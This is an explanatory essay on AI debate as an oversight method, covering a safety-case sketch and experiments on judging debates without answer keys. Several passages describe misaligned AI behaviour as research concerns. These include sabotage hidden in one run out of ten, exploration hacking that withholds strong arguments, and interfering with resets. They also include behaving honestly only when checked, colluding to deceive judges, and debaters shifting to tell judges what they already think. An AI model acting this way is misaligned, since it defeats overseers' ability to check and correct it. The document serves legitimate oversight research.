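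The assumption of independence matters because an agent that wanted to sabotage the work could behave well in nine runs and take five bad actions in the tenth, with the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if the system had chosen it to do the most damage. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating across runs, but they accept that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

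They also propose checking each finished paper in several debates and using it only if it passes them all. This catches more of the errors judges make by chance, but not the systematic ones.

Their fourth claim relies on Christiano's 2021 distinction between low and high stakes. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions can't do much harm. The possible harm depends on how much any one decision can do and how many decisions are made before the next retraining. If no decision can cost more than £1,000 and the company retrains the system after every 50 decisions, it can lose at most £50,000 before it has a chance to correct a new kind of mistake. Retraining won't correct mistakes that the judge doesn't recognise, so the limit on the error rate matters as well.

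In a high-stakes setting, a single decision could be catastrophic, and retraining the system afterwards would be too late, so the third and fourth claims both fail. The developer would need evidence that the system will behave as well in use as it did in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many candidate actions and debating them before the system takes any, which might reduce the error rate but would not solve the problem completely. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about the most serious cases, so the remaining errors might be minor. Both ideas are only hopes at this stage. Buhl and colleagues also expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't operate in low-stakes settings.

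*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment in general. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. According to the paper, AI researchers tend to use one to justify a finished system at deployment. Buhl and colleagues partly avoid this criticism because their sketch includes continued retraining and its main purpose is to identify what researchers still need to find out.

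The first claim fails if a debater deliberately avoids trying a strategy that would earn high rewards, because training can't reinforce what the debater never tries. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say nobody yet knows how to rule it out. A debater might, for example, never use a strong counterargument that it didn't want people to know about. Even with cooperative debaters, ordinary training may not find optimal play in a realistic amount of time.

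The second claim needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. They rely on prover-estimator debate, which requires arguments to be stable, and they don't know how often research questions meet that condition. They expect the system to give no answer when a question doesn't meet it, so if few do, the system would be safe but not very useful. Some truths may also be hard to defend in a debate, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail. And a debater could defend a falsehood by using one word in two senses in different parts of an argument, which a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice.

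The second claim also depends on the human judges the system learns from, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts. They suggest testing judges on mathematics, where the answers are known, but performance there may not carry over to other subjects. In subjects without known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They also leave open how much systematic error would be acceptable, and without that figure a developer couldn't tell whether the judges were good enough.

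## Testing debate on questions without an answer key

Experimenters need an answer key to measure an accuracy gain or to check whether an answer is correct, but debate is meant to settle questions whose answers nobody has. Irving and Askell explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that experimenters can't tell whether a debate reached the correct answer without another source of truth, and that if they had one, they would train a model on it directly.

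### Questions that the experimenter can answer

Researchers usually substitute questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge cannot. Ajeya Cotra named this design "sandwiching" in 2021 because the AI system's ability lies between the judge's and that of the experts who know the answers. Bowman and colleagues applied it to scalable oversight in 2022. The experiments in which only the debaters could read a story follow the same idea, with the story's readers as the experts.

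Irving and Askell had already listed what such a test needs:

1. The experimenters know the true answer.
2. The false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the true one beforehand.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A complete argument for the answer is too long to fit in the debate. Otherwise one side can write out a proof and ignore its opponent.
5. The judge can check some of the facts.
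6. Liars don't give themselves away in ways that an AI system wouldn't, such as by tone of voice or by taking longer to reply.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically reliable result.
8. Optionally, the questions touch on known human biases.
9. Ideally, the questions resemble those that people will want AI systems to answer.

Some of these conditions conflict. The question must be easy enough for the experimenters to be sure of the answer but difficult enough to leave the judge in doubt, and realistic questions like this are hard to find in large numbers. The debaters also have to be good. In an experiment with novices, honest debaters might win only because their opponents haven't learned to lie successfully, as practised debaters would have.

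A debate's format can also make a test fail. In one informal trial, two experts in theoretical computer science debated whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest expert. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding because the judge said very little during the debate. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

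### Carrying a result over to harder questions

Suppose debate raises judges' accuracy from 50% to 85% on questions with an answer key. Several conditions must hold before anyone can expect a similar gain on questions without one.

The gain has to come from the judges' ability to evaluate arguments. Irving and Askell distinguish this ability from knowledge of a subject, which often fails to transfer to other subjects. They hope skill at evaluating arguments transfers better. If it didn't, they would have little confidence in debate on new questions.

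The judge must also lack the same thing on questions with an answer key as on questions without one. In the tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate made most judges more accurate when an article was hidden from them, but it helped only one of four when nothing was hidden.

A judge choosing between two debaters' answers can be right only if one of the answers is correct. Experimenters ensure this by giving one side the answer from the key, but on an open question both sides can be wrong. If one of the two answers is correct on only 60% of open questions, and the judge picks it 85% of the time, the judge will be right on 51% of all open questions.

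Finally, the debaters must behave the same way on questions with and without an answer key. A debater that could tell which questions had a key might argue honestly on those and dishonestly on the rest, and the experimenters could check only the honest debates.

Researchers can partly test this by selecting judges on one subject and trying them on another, or by making the questions harder in steps and seeing whether the gain shrinks. But someone has to know the answers at every step, so applying the results to questions that no expert can answer is still an extrapolation.

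### Four kinds of hard question

A question can be hard for a judge in different ways, which affect what an experiment can measure.

| What makes it hard | Example | Can anyone measure a gain? | Does exact correctness have a meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden source | Why does a character in an unread story lie? | Yes, because the experimenters can read the story | Yes, if the story settles the question |
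| Long reasoning | How many primes are there up to 2²⁰⁰? | Only on questions that someone has solved or a program can check | Yes, even if nobody ever learns the answer |
| Contested fact | Do cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks? | Only as agreement with experts | Yes, but the experts may be wrong |
| No agreed answer | Is it right to break a promise in order to obey the law? | Not as accuracy | Only relative to a chosen standard |

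Even hidden sources can leave the answer in doubt, so Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy on their story questions at 92.5%. The theorems apply directly to long reasoning because they don't require anyone to know the answer in advance.

For questions without an agreed answer, Irving and Askell suggest one possible standard, the philosophical idea of reflective equilibrium. Under this standard, the right answer is the one a person would give if they had their biases pointed out to them, all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. They expect people to disagree even then, so a debate might have different correct outcomes for different judges. They also doubt whether the idea is well defined for real people. The standard would give exact correctness a meaning in principle, but nobody could use it to score a debate.

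### Disputed claims about COVID-19

A judge who holds strong views on a factual question may resist the evidence. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. The questions were 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms. The researchers selected the claims using criteria based largely on Irving and Askell's list.

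Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds about whether a claim was true, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy defended an assigned answer. Judges gave an answer before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
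| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy in both groups by about 7 percentage points. The published percentages imply that judges corrected 74 wrong answers after debates and abandoned 43 correct ones. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate, with the Brier score improving from 0.272 to 0.231, whereas after consultancy it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335.

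The comparison with consultancy probably makes debate look better than it is. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful on average. This selection can't explain why the same people's answers improved during a debate, but less careful judges might have improved less.

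The debaters' sources may also have helped the judges. Both sides could cite web pages, and the researchers supplied accurate ones for the true answer and misinformation for the false one. Accurate pages were easy to find, but the researchers often had to search unreliable websites for misinformation, so some judges may have noticed which side had the more reputable sources. On a question that experts haven't settled, both sides could cite reputable sources.

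The 7 points are strictly a gain in agreement with journal articles. Rahman and colleagues removed claims that depended heavily on the date, but later research could still revise some of the others, such as whether the virus prefers certain temperatures and humidities. A sceptic who distrusts the journals wouldn't count the gain as an improvement. The claims do have true answers, so reaching the correct answer is a reasonable aim, but the experiment can only show how often the side favoured by experts won, and that side lost three debates in ten.

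The researchers also tested 184 claims about climate change, using only language models as judges. Because about 80% of the claims were true, a judge could score that well by calling every claim true, so plain accuracy is a poor measure of what the debates added. Both judges lost much of their accuracy when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, but their verdicts were steadier after debates.

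### Moral questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied questions with no accepted answer, the year before their experiments on science and technology. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which four language models' opinions stayed the same when the wording changed. The four models then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Without an answer key, the researchers couldn't calculate the judge's accuracy, so they studied which debaters won.

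All four models won more often when they defended their own opinion. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the original claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, since lying means defending something one believes to be false. Another possible explanation is that the judge, also a language model, shared many of the debaters' opinions, so a debater who argued for its own view was usually arguing for the judge's view too. The researchers didn't measure the judge's opinions before the debates, but they suggest doing so in future experiments.

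The quality of the arguments could not replace an answer key. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion, but when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments by the same debater for both sides, it rated those against the debater's opinion as clearer and more relevant.

In some of the experiments, the debaters could choose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. If the description suggested that the judge disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched without a description. This matters for training, where both debaters may give the same answer, because on moral questions they might both learn to tell the judge what the judge already thinks.

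Some moral questions have a partial answer key. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving each one a name that sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore test whether debate makes decisions depend less on names. This would measure improvement without a full answer key, but only for that one bias.

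### When the answer key is wrong

Questions with definite answers can also have faulty keys. Experts wrote and vetted the mathematics problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June, after human review, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

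If all those errors had affected the listed answers, a method that always found the correct answer would have scored 58%. Perhaps not all of them did, but even a much smaller share of errors distorts both standards.

Take accuracy gain first. Suppose each question has two candidate answers and the key is wrong on a share e of them, at random. A judge with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

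a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

and the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of the key wrong, a true gain of 20 points shows up as 16. Random errors therefore make debate look less useful than it is.

Errors in the key are worse when the judge shares them. Suppose the people who wrote the key and the unaided judge have the same misconception on 10 questions out of 100. If debate corrects the judge on all 10, the experimenters will record a 10-point drop in accuracy.

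If the aim is to reach the correct answer but the answer key may contain errors, a verdict that disagrees with the key doesn't prove that the debate failed. A perfect score would mean that the wrong answer won wherever the key was wrong. Rechecking only the questions on which the debate and the key disagree would remove the key's errors that count against debate but keep those that count in its favour.

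The lack of a reliable answer key limits what tests can contribute to a safety case. To show that debate produces wrong verdicts less than 0.1% of the time, developers would need a key with fewer than one error in 1,000 answers. Even with a perfect key, they would need about 3,000 debates in a row without a wrong verdict to be 95% confident. The theorems about debate don't require a key, but they rely on assumptions about the judge that only experiments can test.

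### Swapping the order of speakers

One way to test debate without an answer key is to hold the same debate twice, with a different debater speaking first each time, and compare the results. Kovařík and Carey derive what a difference in results implies in their model, where debaters reveal one fact at a time.

Let L be the judge's final belief when the debater arguing for a higher number speaks first, and H the final belief when that debater speaks second. Speaking last is an advantage in this model, so H is at least as large as L. Call the difference between them, H − L, the swing. If the true answer is f, then

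|H − f| + |f − L| ≥ H − L,

because going from L to H by way of f can't be shorter than going directly. At least one of the two distances on the left must therefore be half the swing or more. The debate error in the worst case is the larger of the two distances, so

debate error ≥ (H − L) ÷ 2.

If a judge ends at 50% in one order and 80% in the other, at least one of those answers is off by 15 points or more, whatever the truth is. The larger error is exactly 15 points, half the swing, only if the truth is 65%. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if the order makes a significant difference, the debate is probably far from reaching the truth.

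The inequality holds for any two verdicts on the same question, regardless of who speaks last or whether the debaters play optimally. Two opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question can't both be right, so if 100 such questions are each judged twice and the verdict flips on 30, at least 30 of the 200 verdicts are wrong.

In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral questions, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in nearly every match-up. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge gave the same verdict on a question 84.5% of the time on average, across different debaters and both orders of presentation. If each question had a right answer, at least about 15% of those verdicts would be wrong, whichever side was right.

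A small swing doesn't show that a debate is accurate. In the earlier example about whether three facts are all true, the judge ends at 50% in either order, so the swing is zero, although the true answer is yes. The swing can also be zero when the debaters can't present all the evidence. Suppose a judge starts at 50%, and each debater may show one piece of evidence. Alice has one piece that makes "yes" four times as likely relative to "no". Bob has ten independent pieces that each make "no" twice as likely relative to "yes", but he can show only one. The judge ends at 67% for yes in either order, so the swing is zero, but with all eleven pieces the probability of yes would be 0.4%.

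A judge with a fixed false belief can also pass the order-swap test. A judge who is sure that 91 is prime will accept the wrong count of primes no matter who speaks first. Swapping the order can therefore rule out a bad debate format but can't show that a format is good.

### Do better debaters make judges more accurate?

Researchers can also test whether judges become more accurate on answerable questions as debaters become more skilled. If they do, skill must help the honest side more than the dishonest one, which would be a reason to expect debate to keep working when debaters are more capable than people. If accuracy falls instead, debate is likely to fail with such debaters, when people need it most.

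The early results are encouraging. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, and training debaters through self-play raised a judge's accuracy by 4 points. Both results come from debates about stories that the judge couldn't read, in which a better debater can find better quotations. They may not hold for reasoning that the judge can't follow.

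Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examined the trend over many pairs of models. They gave each model two Elo ratings, as used in chess, one for its success as a judge and one for its success as a debater. They then compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

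On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. The researchers found similar patterns on story questions and logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, capability made little difference for either judges or debaters.

The flat line for debaters is the more useful result, because human judges don't become more capable when a new model is released. The rising line for judges is harder to interpret. A more capable judge can answer more of the questions without a debate, so it would be right more often even if debates added nothing.

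Engels and colleagues also calculated how well a chain of oversight would work, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 rating points, at which the stronger player in chess would win about ten games in eleven, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate. Their estimates for the other three games they tested, including one about finding hidden flaws in code, were between 9.4% and 13.5%.

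Debate's lead is partly an effect of the rules, since a judge who chooses between two answers at random would succeed half the time. The researchers take numerical safety limits as their model, such as the US limit for nuclear reactors of one core damage event in 10,000 years. A failure rate of 48.3% is far from meeting that standard. They also assume that the debaters oppose each other, and warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

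### Checking a single model's answer

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person can check an answer without an answer key or an opposing debater. The person asks one model for details of its argument and checks them. They reject the answer if a check fails and accept it once enough checks pass. If they run out of time first, they reject it by default.

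The guarantee depends on two limits that someone has to supply, one on how often a false claim can pass a check, whatever the model replies, and one on how often the person checking makes a mistake.

Suppose a model is asked to multiply two large tables of numbers (matrices). A person can check the result by multiplying it by a random column of zeros and ones, then multiplying the second original table by the same column, multiplying the first table by what comes out, and comparing the two answers. This takes much less work than repeating the whole calculation, and a wrong result passes at most half the time. A wrong result passes five such checks at most 1 time in 32. If the person also makes a mistake in 2% of the checks, a wrong result passes all five less than 4% of the time, but a correct one passes only about 90% of the time. Adding more checks would catch more wrong results but also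 reject more correct ones.

This guarantee covers each false claim separately, so it comes closer to exact correctness than an average score on test questions does. It applies only to claims with a definite truth value, which excludes most moral questions. It also requires a known chance that a check will expose an error, and for many questions in science or policy, nobody could quantify that chance. The chance is tiny for a long argument with a single flaw, so an opponent who can point to the flaw would be very valuable.

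Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult exam questions, with a second language model checking the answers in place of the person. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. Since no people took part, the simulations don't measure how often a person would make mistakes in checking.
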